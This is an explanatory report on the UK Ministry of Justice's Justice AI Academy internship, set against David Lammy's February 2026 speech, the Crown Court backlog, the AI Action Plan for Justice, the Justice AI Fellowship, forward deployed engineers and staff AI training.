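# The Justice AI Academy of the UK Ministry of Justice

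## What David Lammy announced in February 2026

The Justice AI Academy is a six-month paid internship at the UK Ministry of Justice. It brings students and graduates into the ministry's artificial intelligence (AI) team to work on problems in courts, prisons and probation. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, named the academy in a speech on 24 February 2026 at the Microsoft AI Tour, held at the ExCeL centre in London. The speech, *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, was about the future of the courts.

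Existing staff, such as court clerks and prison officers, learn to use AI through other schemes. The academy does not train them, although its name suggests that it does.

### The ministry, the courts and their staff

The Ministry of Justice is the government department responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. The cabinet minister who heads it is both Lord Chancellor and Secretary of State for Justice, and newspapers usually call the minister the Justice Secretary.

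HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is the ministry agency that runs the courts and tribunals. It employs their civil servants, such as clerks, ushers and the officers who schedule hearings. Neither HMCTS nor the ministry employs the judges, who hold an independent office, and ministers may not tell them how to decide a case. *Judicial Independence* (Norris, 2026), a letter from the current Justice Secretary to another MP, restates that the merits of a judge's decision are a matter for the courts, and that the Lord Chancellor settles disciplinary cases only jointly with the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary. The ministry can therefore set up AI training for court staff on its own authority, but it has to work with the judiciary to train judges.

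Civil service grades set seniority and pay, and the academy pays its interns at Higher Executive Officer (HEO), a junior management grade. Copilot, which comes up throughout the ministry's AI work, is Microsoft's AI assistant. It drafts text, summarises and answers questions, and comes in a basic chat version and a paid version inside the Microsoft 365 office programs.

### The Justice AI Unit and the AI Action Plan for Justice

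The academy belongs to the Justice AI Unit, the ministry's in-house AI team. The unit's director wrote that the team dates from late 2024 and includes engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff (James, 2025, *Welcome to the Justice AI Unit blog*). In January 2025, a government minister said in a written answer to an MP that the department's first Chief AI Officer led the new unit (Dakin, 2025, *Ministry of Justice*).

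On its *About Us* page, the Justice AI Unit lists among its tasks testing and spreading AI products, partnering with outside experts, and supporting ministry staff with "AI literacy, training and adoption". The schemes are easy to confuse because the same team helps both to recruit AI specialists and to train everyone else.

Its main task is to deliver the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025), which came out on 31 July 2025 and has three priorities: to strengthen the foundations for AI (leadership, ethics, data and equipment), to embed AI across the justice system, and to invest in people and partners. The ministry gave itself three years from April 2025, "subject to funding". It planned to spend the first year on foundations and early wins, the second on expanding what had worked, and the third on connecting the tools across the system.

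Under the heading of people and partners, the ministry wrote that it was launching the Justice AI Academy and had already launched the Justice AI Fellowship for senior specialists. Both were therefore public almost seven months before Lammy's speech.

### The backlog

Most of the speech was about delays in the criminal courts. Almost every criminal case in England and Wales starts in a magistrates' court, where lay magistrates or a district judge deal with the less serious offences. More serious cases go to the Crown Court, either for trial by jury or for sentence. Lammy said that around 38,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in 2019 and almost 80,000 in early 2026. He also said that the average victim waited more than 250 days for a case to finish, and 423 days in rape cases.

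Official counts support his figures for the backlog. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) gives 38,341 open Crown Court cases at the end of 2019. The Ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025), the latest release when Lammy spoke, recorded more than 79,000 at the end of September 2025. According to the Ministry, the number reached 80,462 by the end of December 2025 and 80,829 by 30 June 2026. Growth slowed from about 6,000 cases during 2025 to fewer than 400 in the first half of 2026. The backlog was still growing between April and June 2026, when the Crown Court received 28,234 cases and finished 27,837.

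Lammy proposed to reduce the backlog through extra money, reform of which court hears which case, and modernisation, including technology. He said the backlog would reach around 200,000 cases by 2035 if the government did nothing. The extra money would bring that down to roughly 174,000, and reform to about 87,000. He gave no figure for modernisation, but hoped that more efficient courts could "really bear down on the caseload". He therefore did not estimate how many cases AI tools or an internship might remove from the backlog.

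The evidence Lammy gave for AI came from probation, where officers had used Justice Transcribe, the ministry's tool for recording and writing up meetings with offenders, in more than 150,000 meetings. He credited it with saving over 25,000 hours. That is about ten minutes a meeting. He did not explain how the ministry had measured the saving. Legal Futures' *Lammy backs LawtechUK for next three years*, a trade press report on the speech, wrongly attributed these results to Copilot, which Lammy had mentioned separately just before.

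### One clause about the academy

Lammy announced the academy early in the speech, among several promises about AI. After saying that the ministry would invest more in the Justice AI Unit, he said that the government would go further. It would work more closely with Microsoft and others, try out products from British start-ups and draw on leading people from industry. It would also be "launching a Justice AI academy and fellowship programme" to "bring in the best graduates and AI engineers". He then turned to the state of the courts and did not mention the academy again.

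In its action plan, the Ministry of Justice described an academy for top graduates of AI and data science courses and a separate fellowship for senior people. Lammy's phrase alone could describe one programme or two, but the plan shows that "graduates" refers to the academy and "AI engineers" to the fellowship. "Bring in" also fits the plan, since both schemes recruit from outside the ministry. The clause doesn't mention training existing staff, although Lammy had spoken a moment earlier of putting AI into their hands.

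Lammy did not say how many places the academy had, what its members would learn, what it would cost or when it would start, and he did not name a partner. Microsoft hosted the event and wrote in its own account that the government had chosen the event for the announcement on modernising the courts, but Lammy gave the company no role in the academy.

Lammy mentioned the academy only in passing. Some vagueness is normal in a minister's speech, but he was specific about other plans that day. He wanted 21,000 magistrates by 2029 and promised £1.5 million a year for three years to support lawtech, the industry that makes technology for legal work. He also listed what J-AI, a planned scheduling assistant for judges, would do.

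The trade press repeated the clause without adding to it. Legal Futures quoted it almost in full. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* gave the academy more prominence than Lammy had, listing it in the subheading as the first of several initiatives to transform the courts. The subheading could easily be misread as describing a scheme for court staff, but the article later gives the academy's correct purpose, which is to attract graduates and engineers.

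### The £12 million

Shortly before he mentioned the academy, Lammy promised "over £12 million in additional funding" for the next financial year, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027. The order of his sentences does not support the reading, found in some summaries of the speech, that this is the budget of the academy and the fellowship. He said that the ministry would invest more in the Justice AI Unit, described the unit's work beside frontline staff, and then gave the figure, adding that the money would expand the ministry's AI capabilities. He discussed Microsoft, the start-ups, the academy and the fellowship only afterwards, once he had said that the government would go "even further".

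Legal Futures and Computer Weekly both took the passage to mean that the money was for the unit. Since the unit runs the academy, some of the £12 million may well pay for interns. Lammy gave no breakdown, so £12 million is the most the academy could receive from this increase, and its share could be very small or nothing.

The £12 million is also modest compared with the day's other announcements. That morning the government had published *Highest ever courts funding deal agreed to deliver faster, fairer justice*, a press release on a settlement of £2.785 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27, up from £2.538 billion the year before. The £12 million is less than 0.5% of the 2026/27 settlement.

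### The documents that accompanied the speech

The same morning release said Lammy would speak later that day about greater use of AI in the courts, but it did not mention an academy.

A longer release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*, followed the speech. Much of it is about scheduling: a national framework for deciding when courts hear cases, an AI assistant to help with the timetable, and "Blitz" courts, which take many similar cases together over a short period. The rest covers video hearings, filming judges as they pass sentence, extra staff to move cases along, and bus lanes for prison vans. The release also mentions using AI to transcribe hearings, anonymise documents and summarise judgments, but it doesn't mention the academy, the fellowship, the Justice AI Unit or the £12 million.

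They are also absent from the written statement to MPs, the UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). Most of that statement is an interim reply to Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who had led an independent review of the criminal courts, and a recruitment scheme would have been out of place there. But the final section, on broader modernisation, mentions the £1.5 million a year for lawtech and omits the increase for the ministry's own AI team, which was at least eight times as large.

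The academy is most likely absent because the ministry had already announced it the previous summer and had no new decision to report to Parliament. Officials may also have regarded an internship as a staffing matter rather than a policy. Neither explanation fits the £12 million as well, because Lammy presented that money as additional.

Lammy also wrote to three parliamentary committees. *Correspondence from The Rt Hon David Lammy MP* (2026) went to the House of Commons Justice Committee, *Letter dated 24 February 2026 from The Right Honourable David Lammy MP* (2026) went to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, and *Letter from David Lammy MP* (2026) went to the Lords Constitution Committee. Parliament published the letter to the Constitution Committee on 27 February. Parliament's records give the subject of all three letters as court modernisation, which is also the title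 of the written statement.

### Lammy's successor

Lammy no longer runs the ministry. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. The Global Legal Post's *New UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham rings changes* reported that he replaced Lammy with Alex Norris. The government's *Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026) lists Norris as both Lord Chancellor and Secretary of State for Justice. Norris was still in office in mid-November, when Rose (2026), in *Lord Chancellor outlines ambition for National Legal Service*, reported on his plans to make early legal advice and legal aid easier to get.

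Norris has kept some of Lammy's programme, but by early October 2026 he had dropped a central part of it. Lammy had wanted judges to try Crown Court cases without a jury when the likely sentence was up to three years. *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (Lithgow, 2026) reports Norris's argument that the legislation would be complicated to implement and would slow down the other reforms. The ministry presented the change as a gain in speed in its release *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Lammy's forecast of 87,000 cases assumed reforms that included the judge-only trials, so it no longer matches government policy.

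Technology has stayed on the government's agenda. On 12 October the government published its response to Leveson, and the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) led with a trial of virtual remand hearings, in which a court decides by video link whether to hold a defendant in custody before trial. The academy depends on the three-year AI Action Plan for Justice, not on the courts legislation, and the plan runs until spring 2028 if the funding lasts.

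## The Justice AI Academy internship

The Ministry of Justice wrote in its July 2025 plan that it was "launching" the academy. It then advertised four places, with a closing date of 17 September 2025 and interviews planned for 9 and 10 October. Lammy also used the word "launching" in his February 2026 speech, more than five months after recruitment started. The ministry advertised one more place the following September.

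The 2025 advert gives no start date. Successful applicants had to pass security checks after their interviews, so they could hardly have started much before November 2025. A six-month internship starting then would have ended in May 2026, so if the ministry filled the places, its first interns were probably at work when Lammy spoke. He may have meant a second round or a larger programme, or he may just have called a recent scheme new. The internships could only have begun in February 2026 if the autumn recruitment had failed.

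### Why the ministry wanted interns

The plan lists the academy under the heading "Attract, develop and retain technical talent". The Ministry of Justice said the civil service struggles to hire AI specialists because private employers pay more and the government hires slowly. It also said the shortage of people with AI skills was growing. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's national AI strategy, had proposed new university courses designed with industry. The ministry argued that graduates would also need a way into jobs in fields such as justice, and it intended the academy to provide one. The academy would take "top graduates from the nation's leading AI and data science programs" and have them work on justice problems alongside ministry staff.

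The internship lets the academy reach people early, when they have less experience to offer a private employer and the ministry has a better chance of competing for them. It also gives both sides six months to find out whether they suit each other. Both obstacles to hiring remain, because the internship does not raise the pay of permanent posts and a graduate who wants one still has to apply through the usual slow process.

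In this part of the plan, the ministry set no target for the number of interns and named no university or company as a partner. Under the next heading, it promised its existing staff separate courses and support.

### A conflicting description

The Ministry of Justice's *Head of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, an advert for a senior post in the Justice AI Unit, gives the academy a different purpose, apparently that of training existing staff. According to the advert, the unit equips the ministry's workforce "through a Justice AI Academy that offers literacy programmes, technical training, certifications" and help with adopting AI.

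The Ministry of Justice posted the advert on 15 August 2025, two weeks after the plan came out, but the attached job description may date from two months before the plan. Its name ends in "270525", which is how a British official would write 27 May 2025. If that is when someone drafted it, the ministry reused it without updating it.

The ministry's later documents are consistent with the academy being an internship programme. The ministry called it "a dedicated programme aimed at providing hands-on experience" in its 2025 internship advert and wrote in the 2026 advert that it was for "emerging talent". In autumn 2025 the ministry was looking for a deputy director to lead the use of AI assistants across the department. The duties in the Ministry of Justice's *Candidate Information Pack* for that post include making sure that staff have the skills to use AI well, but not running an academy.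 The academy does not appear in the Ministry of Justice's *Head of Engagement*, a 2026 advert for the person in charge of the Justice AI Unit's recruitment, learning and staff campaigns, or in the list of tasks on the unit's website.

The most likely explanation is that officials first used the name for a planned programme of staff training and had given it to the internship by July 2025. The evidence is not conclusive, because an academy could exist without appearing in a list of someone's duties, and officials may still use the name more loosely among themselves. But the plan is the ministry's formal statement of policy, and the places the ministry has advertised under the academy's name are internships.

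### The 2025 internship for programmers

In its 2025 advert, the Ministry of Justice required applicants to have a bachelor's or master's degree in AI, computer science, mathematics or a related subject, so the advert was for graduates and not for students partway through a first degree. Applicants also had to be proficient in Python, the programming language most AI developers use, and in its libraries for machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. The ministry wanted people who coded for their own interest and cared about the ethical use of AI in criminal justice.

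The ministry also wanted, but did not require, experience with software that processes language, predicts outcomes or analyses images, with cloud computing, and with earlier AI projects in justice or policing. These are fairly specialised skills for a new graduate. Anyone with most of them could probably have applied for an ordinary junior job in the technology industry.

Civil service nationality rules also limited who could apply. The internship was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, EU citizens with settled or pre-settled status, and a few smaller groups. An American or Chinese graduate of a British AI course would not normally have qualified.

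Each intern would spend the six months on one project, working with the unit's engineers, its product specialists and the staff who help colleagues adopt AI. The ministry gave three examples:

- automating office work, such as managing email and drafting documents;
- supporting changes to services, for example by working on the probation tool Justice Transcribe;
- exploring predictive models for assessing risk and for tailoring rehabilitation to individual offenders.

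A wrong estimate of the danger that an offender poses can affect that person's liberty or someone else's safety, while a badly drafted email wastes a few minutes. The ministry's plan calls for rigorous testing and careful oversight of AI in such decisions. The ministry's data scientists already maintain statistical tools that help staff judge the risk of reoffending, so an intern with a predictive project would have experienced colleagues to learn from. The word "exploring" also suggests research rather than a model that officers would soon use. The ministry did not promise anyone any of the three projects, and the advert cannot show which ones the interns eventually worked on.

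Each intern would also have a mentor and a personal learning and development plan. The ministry listed no courses, dedicated study time or qualification, so the academy is closer to a supervised work placement than to a school. What an intern learns depends mostly on the project and on how much time the mentor can spare.

The posts were at the ministry's headquarters, 102 Petty France in London. The ministry's job description, *Justice AI Academy Intern*, required interns to spend 60% of their working week, or three days out of five, in the office. A graduate from another part of the country would therefore have needed somewhere to stay in or near London for six months. The pay was £40,014 to £42,859 a year, or at least £20,007 before tax for the six months.

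To apply, candidates wrote a statement of up to 750 words about why they wanted to join and how they met the essential requirements. Those who got through gave a presentation and had an interview. The interview covered four of the standard civil service "behaviours" that government departments use to judge how people work: communicating and influencing, managing a quality service, delivering at pace, and changing and improving.

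Python was essential, but the ministry did not list a coding test. Unless the assessors added one later, they had to judge how well people could program from a short statement, a presentation and a conversation about working habits. A good assessor can learn a lot by asking an applicant to talk through a personal project, but applicants who wrote and spoke well still had an advantage over those who were better at programming than at describing it.

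### The 2026 internship for a communicator

The ministry's next advertisement, *Justice AI Academy Creative Intern*, had a closing date of 16 September 2026 and offered one place to someone who would help explain the Justice AI Unit's work. The intern writes and edits text, takes photographs, makes videos, posts on social media and updates the unit's website. The intern also supports events and prepares communications for the introduction of new AI tools.

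The ministry thought the post would suit a student or recent graduate in a subject such as journalism, marketing, design or film. It did not ask for Python or list a degree as a requirement. Formal professional experience was "not essential", and applicants could point to student societies, volunteering, freelance work or their own creative projects. They could work part-time alongside a university course if the ministry could agree suitable hours. The 2025 advert had been for graduates, but this one was also open to people still at university.

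The internship again lasted six months in London, with a mentor and structured development. The salary range was unchanged, so inflation had slightly reduced its value over the year, but it was still generous for a post that a student with no professional experience could get. The grade was again HEO, which determined the intern's pay but indicated little about the level of responsibility. The ministry made clear that the intern would not manage anyone, set the communications strategy or be responsible for dealing with senior people.

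The announced selection process was more thorough than in 2025. Applicants sent a CV as well as a statement, and the ministry asked them to describe one or two pieces of creative work they were proud of. Those who passed the first sift would receive a communications brief a week in advance and present their response online in 30 minutes. Assessors would look for good ideas, an understanding of the audience and clear communication, and would care less about professional polish. An in-person panel interview would follow. The brief would test the creative applicants on a sample of the work, and the ministry had not announced such a test for the programmers.

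The ministry's advice about using AI in applications had also become a little more relaxed. In 2025 it warned that presenting AI-generated ideas or experiences as one's own could count as plagiarism. It repeated the warning in 2026, but began by saying that AI "can be a useful tool to support your application".

The "AI" in the academy's name now describes the team that interns join better than the skills they learn. The 2025 internship required AI skills, which the intern used every day. The 2026 creative internship requires only curiosity about AI. The intern will try out AI tools for producing content, but will mainly practise writing, design and film-making.

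The creative internship fits the part of the plan in which the ministry promised to keep staff, partners and the public informed about its AI work. The unit is introducing new tools to a very large workforce, and the intern helps explain them in language that a prison officer or a court clerk can follow. The internship is the academy's clearest link with the training of existing staff, although the intern supports the communications and does not teach the courses. It does not fit well with the ministry's original argument, which was about a shortage of AI specialists, and it does not match how Lammy had described the academy only about seven months earlier.

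One advert for one place is not much evidence of a lasting change. The ministry may have replaced technical interns with creative ones, or it may be taking both. Under both adverts, the ministry could keep a reserve list of applicants who had done well but missed out, and use it for up to 12 months to fill "the same or similar roles" without advertising again. It could therefore have brought in more programmers from the 2025 list during much of 2026. The two adverts offered five places in total, but the actual number of interns could be higher or lower.

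### Size and cost

With four interns, the academy cannot make much difference to the general level of AI skill in the ministry, which put its workforce at 95,000 in the action plan. It matters more to the Justice AI Unit. In autumn 2025 the ministry was recruiting a deputy director to lead about ten people, and four extra programmers would be a noticeable addition to a team of that size.

The adverts allow a rough estimate of the cost. At the minimum salary of £40,014, one full-time intern earns £20,007 in six months, and four earn £80,028. The ministry also contributes to their pensions, and its 2026 advert put the contribution at 28.97% of salary, or £11,592 a year at the minimum. At that rate, four interns cost about £103,000 in total, or about £110,500 if all four are at the top of the salary range. These figures leave out the employer's national insurance, equipment, recruitment and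 mentors' time. The mentors' time may well be the largest of these, because experienced AI staff are expensive and the ministry finds them hard to hire.

Even the higher figure is less than 1% of Lammy's £12 million, although this comparison only shows scale and is not a budget. The £12 million probably did not cover most of the first round's costs, because interns who started in November 2025 would have earned five of their six months' pay before the new financial year began in April 2026. The ministry had also planned and advertised the first four places without the extra money.

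The creative internship falls mainly within the year that the £12 million covers. A full-time intern on the minimum salary costs about £25,800 including the pension contribution, or roughly 0.2% of the increase. A part-time intern costs less. At that cost, salaries are unlikely to be the reason the academy is small. A shortage of mentors, or of projects that a newcomer can finish in six months, is a more plausible reason, though the ministry has not explained the numbers it chose.

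### After the six months

The internship does not lead automatically to a job. In the plan, the Ministry of Justice wrote only that interns would be able to "apply for permanent positions if available", and it did not mention permanent posts in the two adverts. Civil service appointments normally require fair and open competition, so an intern would probably have to compete with outside applicants. Six months in the unit would help, because the intern would know its tools and have finished work to discuss at interview. However, a graduate who needs a salary may not be able to wait for a vacancy.

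The academy's success depends largely on whether graduates stay in the justice system at this point. The ministry justified the academy as a way to bring in scarce skills, and a graduate who leaves for a private company after six months takes most of those skills away. The project may survive, and the ministry may gain a contact in the industry, but neither does much to relieve the shortage.

The plan and the adverts do not give the figures needed to judge this: the number of applicants, the number of interns appointed and the number who stayed on. They also do not include the interns' own accounts of what they learned, or show whether courts, prisons or probation offices now use anything an intern built. In the plan, the ministry promised to measure each AI product by criteria such as accuracy, user satisfaction and time saved, but it set no comparable measures for the academy. Because the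 first round had only four interns, a short account of the four projects and where each person went next would answer most of these questions.

The most natural next step for a technical intern is an engineering post in the same unit. The Ministry of Justice has a career framework designed to attract forward deployed engineers at different stages of their careers. These engineers build software alongside the people who will use it. The creative intern has no equally obvious route and would probably have to look for a communications job elsewhere in the ministry or in another department.

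## The Justice AI Fellowship and the forward deployed engineers

The fellowship that Lammy mentioned alongside the academy predates it. On 10 June 2025, seven weeks before the action plan came out, James, the director of the Justice AI Unit, wrote that the unit had already launched the fellowship. In the plan, the Ministry of Justice said the fellowship would bring "senior-level AI and transformation specialists" into government. In the civil service, "transformation" means redesigning how an organisation works, so the ministry was not looking only for programmers.

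The ministry took its inspiration from the No. 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings outside specialists into the Prime Minister's office and government departments. James was a No. 10 fellow during the pandemic, when he worked on predicting demand for hospital beds from sewage measurements.

The ministry has published very little else about its own fellowship. It has not said how many fellows there are, how long they stay, what they earn or how it chooses them, and it has not credited a fellow with building any particular tool. The Justice AI Unit published eight blog posts between June 2025 and September 2026, and none is about the fellowship's members or results.

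However, one of the eight is probably by a fellow, since Phil Brown, a professor, gives his title as "AI Fellow, Justice AI Unit". In *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean*, Brown argued in May 2026 that it is not enough to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks what an automated system produces. He wrote that AI can increasingly take over professional judgement, and that a badly designed system could strengthen central control and leave frontline staff with less discretion. He wanted the ministry to judge productivity by results such as less reoffending and manageable workloads, not simply by time saved. By that standard, the ministry could not tell whether Justice Transcribe is a success from the 25,000 hours that Lammy credited to it without also knowing what probation officers did with the extra time.

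The unit also seems to get some fellows from No. 10. In *Rewiring the State*, a talk to AI engineers, Mulgrew (2026) described a fellow called Will who had left Harvard and founded a start-up in California. By his second week, Will had the keys to Wandsworth prison in London. Mulgrew runs the No. 10 fellowship, so Will is probably one of its fellows on a placement with the ministry.

Lammy said the academy and the fellowship would bring in "AI engineers", but most of the engineers the Ministry of Justice has publicly recruited hold permanent posts as forward deployed engineers. The ministry first advertised for them on 10 June 2025, the day James wrote about the fellowship. Officials may have seen the two as parts of one recruitment drive. But the ministry did not mention the fellowship in the engineers' adverts, and a fellowship is not normally a permanent job.

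### A separate fellowship for academics

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds much of the country's research, has a scheme with a similar name, the *MoJ AI evidence fellowship* (2026), which is separate from the Justice AI Fellowship. It is for an early or mid-career academic with strong machine learning skills, who will work in the ministry's Analysis Directorate, outside the Justice AI Unit.

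The subject is evidence synthesis, which means combining the findings of many studies to see what the research as a whole supports. The fellow might build a prototype AI tool to help the ministry's analysts do this. The job includes finding ways round limited access to academic journals and restrictions on copying their articles. UKRI also expects the fellow to publish original research, which the ministry does not ask of its engineers.

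UKRI has published much more about this post than the ministry has about its own fellowship. The fellow spends three months preparing at two days a week, then 12 months on the main placement at three to five days a week, and finally three months sharing the results at two days a week. The 18 months amount to about 10 to 14 months of full-time work. UKRI expects a start in May 2027, so the post would finish in autumn 2028, several months after the ministry's three-year AI plan ends.

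Neither scheme is part of the Open-Source AI Fellowship, a 12-month programme that Meta funds. The UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* describes that fellowship.

### How an engineer works on site

The role of forward deployed engineer comes from Palantir, an American data company whose engineers work alongside its customers. The ministry introduced its first three, Francis Webb, Elliott Phillips and Thomas Horrobin, in November 2025. James and Lhuillier wrote in *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers* that no UK government department had used software engineers in this way before.

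James and Lhuillier thought that government programmers usually work too far from the people who use their software. Researchers, designers and workshops often come between the two. They accepted that these can be useful, but thought it was better still for the engineer to see the problem in person.

They gave the example of a probation officer who has to use 15 systems to write one report. An engineer sitting beside the officer can see which systems the officer opens and what the officer has to copy between them, while an engineer in a distant office might learn only that reports take too long. The engineer beside the officer could then build a rough tool that gathers the information in one place, let the officer try it, and fix whatever goes wrong. Under the ministry's job description, the engineer would then put the tool into live use and get more staff to adopt it. James and Lhuillier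 did not say whether anyone has built a tool for this problem.

*Forward-Deployed AI Engineering in UK Government Justice System* (2026) is a summary by ZenML, a software company, of a talk by members of the unit. Because it is second-hand, it is weaker evidence than the unit's own blog. According to the summary, the engineers spend two or three days a week with frontline staff. They switch on new features for some users first, then either extend or remove them. Staff message the engineers directly when something breaks.

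Many prisons have no Wi-Fi, either for security reasons or because thick Victorian walls block the signal. The engineers therefore make tools that work offline and send their data later. A programmer who had never visited a prison could easily have built something that needed a constant connection.

This way of working can conflict with the ministry's controls. The speakers complained that approval committees can take months and may include people who have never been inside a prison. The engineers therefore build a prototype, try it with staff and take the results to the committee. A committee can judge a working tool better than a written proposal, but staff may already like the tool by then, which makes it harder to refuse. The speakers also said they involve trade unions, ethics committees and policy staff from the beginning. This is a much stronger safeguard if those groups can still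 stop a project than if they can only suggest changes.

### What the engineers have built

In April 2026, Webb described his first six months in *What the FDE role means on the ground*. He had spent most of his time on prisons, where the problems included staffing and managing prisoners' cases. He wrote that thousands of frontline staff depended on the team's products, but did not name a product or give any measured results.

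Other accounts are just as brief. Mulgrew mentioned work on stopping drugs from getting into prisons but did not explain how it operates. ZenML mentions an engineer developing software to analyse prison CCTV so that staff can spot trouble before it gets worse. It also describes, without naming, a probation tool that went from a first version to every probation office in England and Wales within a few months. Two engineers did most of the work.

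Justice Transcribe has the best published results, but the first three engineers cannot take credit for them because the tool predates their jobs. It grew out of a general tool for writing up meetings, built by the Incubator for AI, another government team. According to AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, many users found the general tool complicated and ignored its features. Tests with different groups showed that probation staff were promising users, so the team worked with the ministry to make a simpler version for them. By July 2025 the Ministry of Justice was reporting that the tool had halved the time officers spent on notes in early trials, and that officers rated their satisfaction with it at 4.5 out of 5. These results support the idea of building with frontline staff.

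Nearly all the published examples of the engineers' work come from prisons and probation. James and Lhuillier included court clerks among the people the engineers would work with, and Webb wrote about poor communication between courts and prisons, but none of them described a tool for court staff. The engineers' known work has little to do with the court delays that took up most of Lammy's speech.

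### The figure of 40 engineers

The claim that the unit has about 40 engineers comes from ZenML's summary of the talk. ZenML writes "approximately 40 engineers" in the introduction but later gives a total of roughly 40 people, most of them engineers.

The second version is more likely to be right. Not everyone in the unit is an engineer, and the speakers reportedly compared their 40 people with the 300 that a traditional government team would need for the same output, which sounds like a comparison of whole teams. The three engineers James and Lhuillier introduced are only a small part of the 40, and the ministry's adverts from 2025 and 2026 offer far too few posts to account for the rest. Some of the others may be data scientists, contractors or engineers who look after the unit's shared systems.

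The ministry does not appear to have published its own headcount for the unit. If the unit did have about 40 people in mid-2026, it had one person for roughly every 2,400 ministry staff, so its engineers could work alongside very few of the people who might use their tools.

### Posts and pay

In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Forward Deployed Engineer* advert offered four permanent posts at Grade 6, a senior grade in the civil service, with salaries from £68,967 to £83,585. The ministry introduced three engineers that November. It may have failed to fill the fourth post, or the fourth person may have started later.

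By June 2026 the Ministry of Justice had created a career framework with three levels. It pairs engineers at the first level with a senior colleague and does not expect them "to arrive fully formed". Engineers at the second level lead complex projects and mentor others, and those at the third set the technical direction for several products or teams. The table compares the academy internship with the two levels that the ministry advertised in mid-2026.

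| Role | Grade | Places | Salary outside London | Salary in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy intern | HEO | 4 in 2025, 1 in 2026 | No posts | £40,014 to £42,859 |
| Forward Deployed Engineer I | Senior Executive Officer | 4 | £42,914 to £46,182 | £49,325 to £53,081 |
| Forward Deployed Engineer III | Grade 6 | 5 | £71,381 to £80,419 | £75,674 to £85,257 |

The starting salary for a first-level engineer in London is £9,311 more than an intern's, or about 23%. At the third level, the London starting salary is nearly 90% higher than an intern's. Outside London, the lowest engineer salary is only £55 above the top of the intern's range. Engineers on this lower national rate have to travel to London at least once a week.

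The larger difference is job security, since the engineers' posts are permanent and the internship ends after six months. The first-level post is only one grade above the internship, and applicants need some experience of building and deploying software in a real setting, which a technical intern could gain in the unit. The timing also suited the first interns, who probably finished in May 2026, as applications for the four first-level posts closed on 29 June. The ministry did not reserve the posts for former interns or say whether any applied.

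### Whether the schemes make hiring easier

Low pay and slow recruitment deter AI specialists, so the Ministry of Justice promised in its action plan to work with other departments on faster hiring, competitive pay and clearer career paths.

The ministry has made the most progress on career paths. In 2025 it advertised only for experienced engineers. An engineer can now join near the start of a career and see how to reach Grade 6 through technical work. The framework also lets the ministry hire people before they have the experience that attracts the highest private-sector offers.

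Recruitment has probably become somewhat faster. Applicants in 2025 sent a CV and written answers, and the ministry planned to interview them in a single week in July. Webb started around the beginning of October, more than three months after applications closed, although notice periods and security checks may explain part of the delay. In its 2026 advert for third-level engineers, the ministry asked only for a CV at first and planned interviews about every two weeks, so applicants no longer had to wait for one fixed round. The ministry has not published how long it takes to fill a post.

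The ministry also tests engineers on a realistic technical problem and then discusses their approach with them for 30 minutes. This checks ability better than the presentation and interview the ministry announced for the first interns. Candidates who pass still have an interview on the standard civil service behaviours.

The Ministry of Justice advertised its third-level job, *Forward Deployed Engineer III*, in March 2026 and again on 27 May. The second advert was due to close on 26 June, but the ministry later extended the deadline to 28 September. It may have kept the vacancy open because the team was growing, or because it could not find enough suitable people.

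Pay remains the hardest problem. The Grade 6 salaries rose by 2% to 3.5% between the 2025 and 2026 adverts, which looks like an ordinary annual increase rather than an attempt to match private employers. According to Mulgrew, digital specialists in government earn 35% less than their private-sector counterparts, and the gap in senior roles is about £30,000.

One private advert suggests a gap of at least that size. Capitol AI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026) offered £100,000 to £150,000 for a London engineer with six or more years' experience. The ministry pays a third-level engineer in London at most £85,257, £14,743 less than the start-up's minimum. A single advert cannot establish the market rate, but this one is for the same kind of job in the same city and year.

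The ministry's pension narrows the difference. In the March 2026 version of its advert, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, the ministry offered engineers the same 28.97% contribution as interns. If that counts as pay, a third-level engineer in London receives between about £97,600 and £110,000 a year, which overlaps with the bottom of Capitol AI's range, excluding any pension or shares the company provides. Many engineers in their twenties or thirties would still prefer money they can spend now, particularly in London.

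The ministry therefore has to attract people partly through the work itself, and it has had some success. Webb, who spent four years at Palantir before he joined, wrote that he had doubted a government department would let him choose his own problems, users and tools, but that the ministry had done so. His account is limited evidence, because he wrote it on his employer's website while the unit was recruiting, and engineers who turned the ministry down for better pay have no reason to write about it. Still, giving him this freedom costs the ministry little, and a private company may not be able to offer equally important problems.

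A fellowship could also help with pay, because a senior specialist may accept a lower salary for a year more readily than for a whole career. The ministry has not published the length or pay of the Justice AI Fellowship, so it is unclear whether it works this way. How many of the permanent engineers stay will be a better test of whether interesting work can make up for the lower salary. The first of them completed a year in the job around October 2026.

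## AI training for the ministry's existing staff

The interns and engineers are a tiny part of a workforce of about 95,000, which includes prison officers, probation officers and court clerks. In its action plan, the Ministry of Justice promised an AI assistant for all existing staff, a machine-learning course for digital specialists, wider training for other groups, and a network of colleagues who can help. It has delivered the assistant, but there is much less evidence about the training.

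The Ministry of Justice wrote in the plan that 36% of its staff reported a lack of confidence in using digital tools, which would be about 34,000 people. It added that "even fewer have AI knowledge", presumably meaning fewer than felt confident with digital tools. It did not say when it asked staff, how many answered or how it worded the question. Across government, only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to the Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025).

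### AI for All

AI for All is the ministry's campaign to give every member of staff a secure AI assistant by December 2025, with "tailored training and support". The ministry met the deadline for the assistant. It had already reported, in a case study in the July 2025 plan, that all staff had access to a secure version of the basic Copilot Chat. The December promise may have referred to a better assistant, or the ministry may not have updated the plan's main text.

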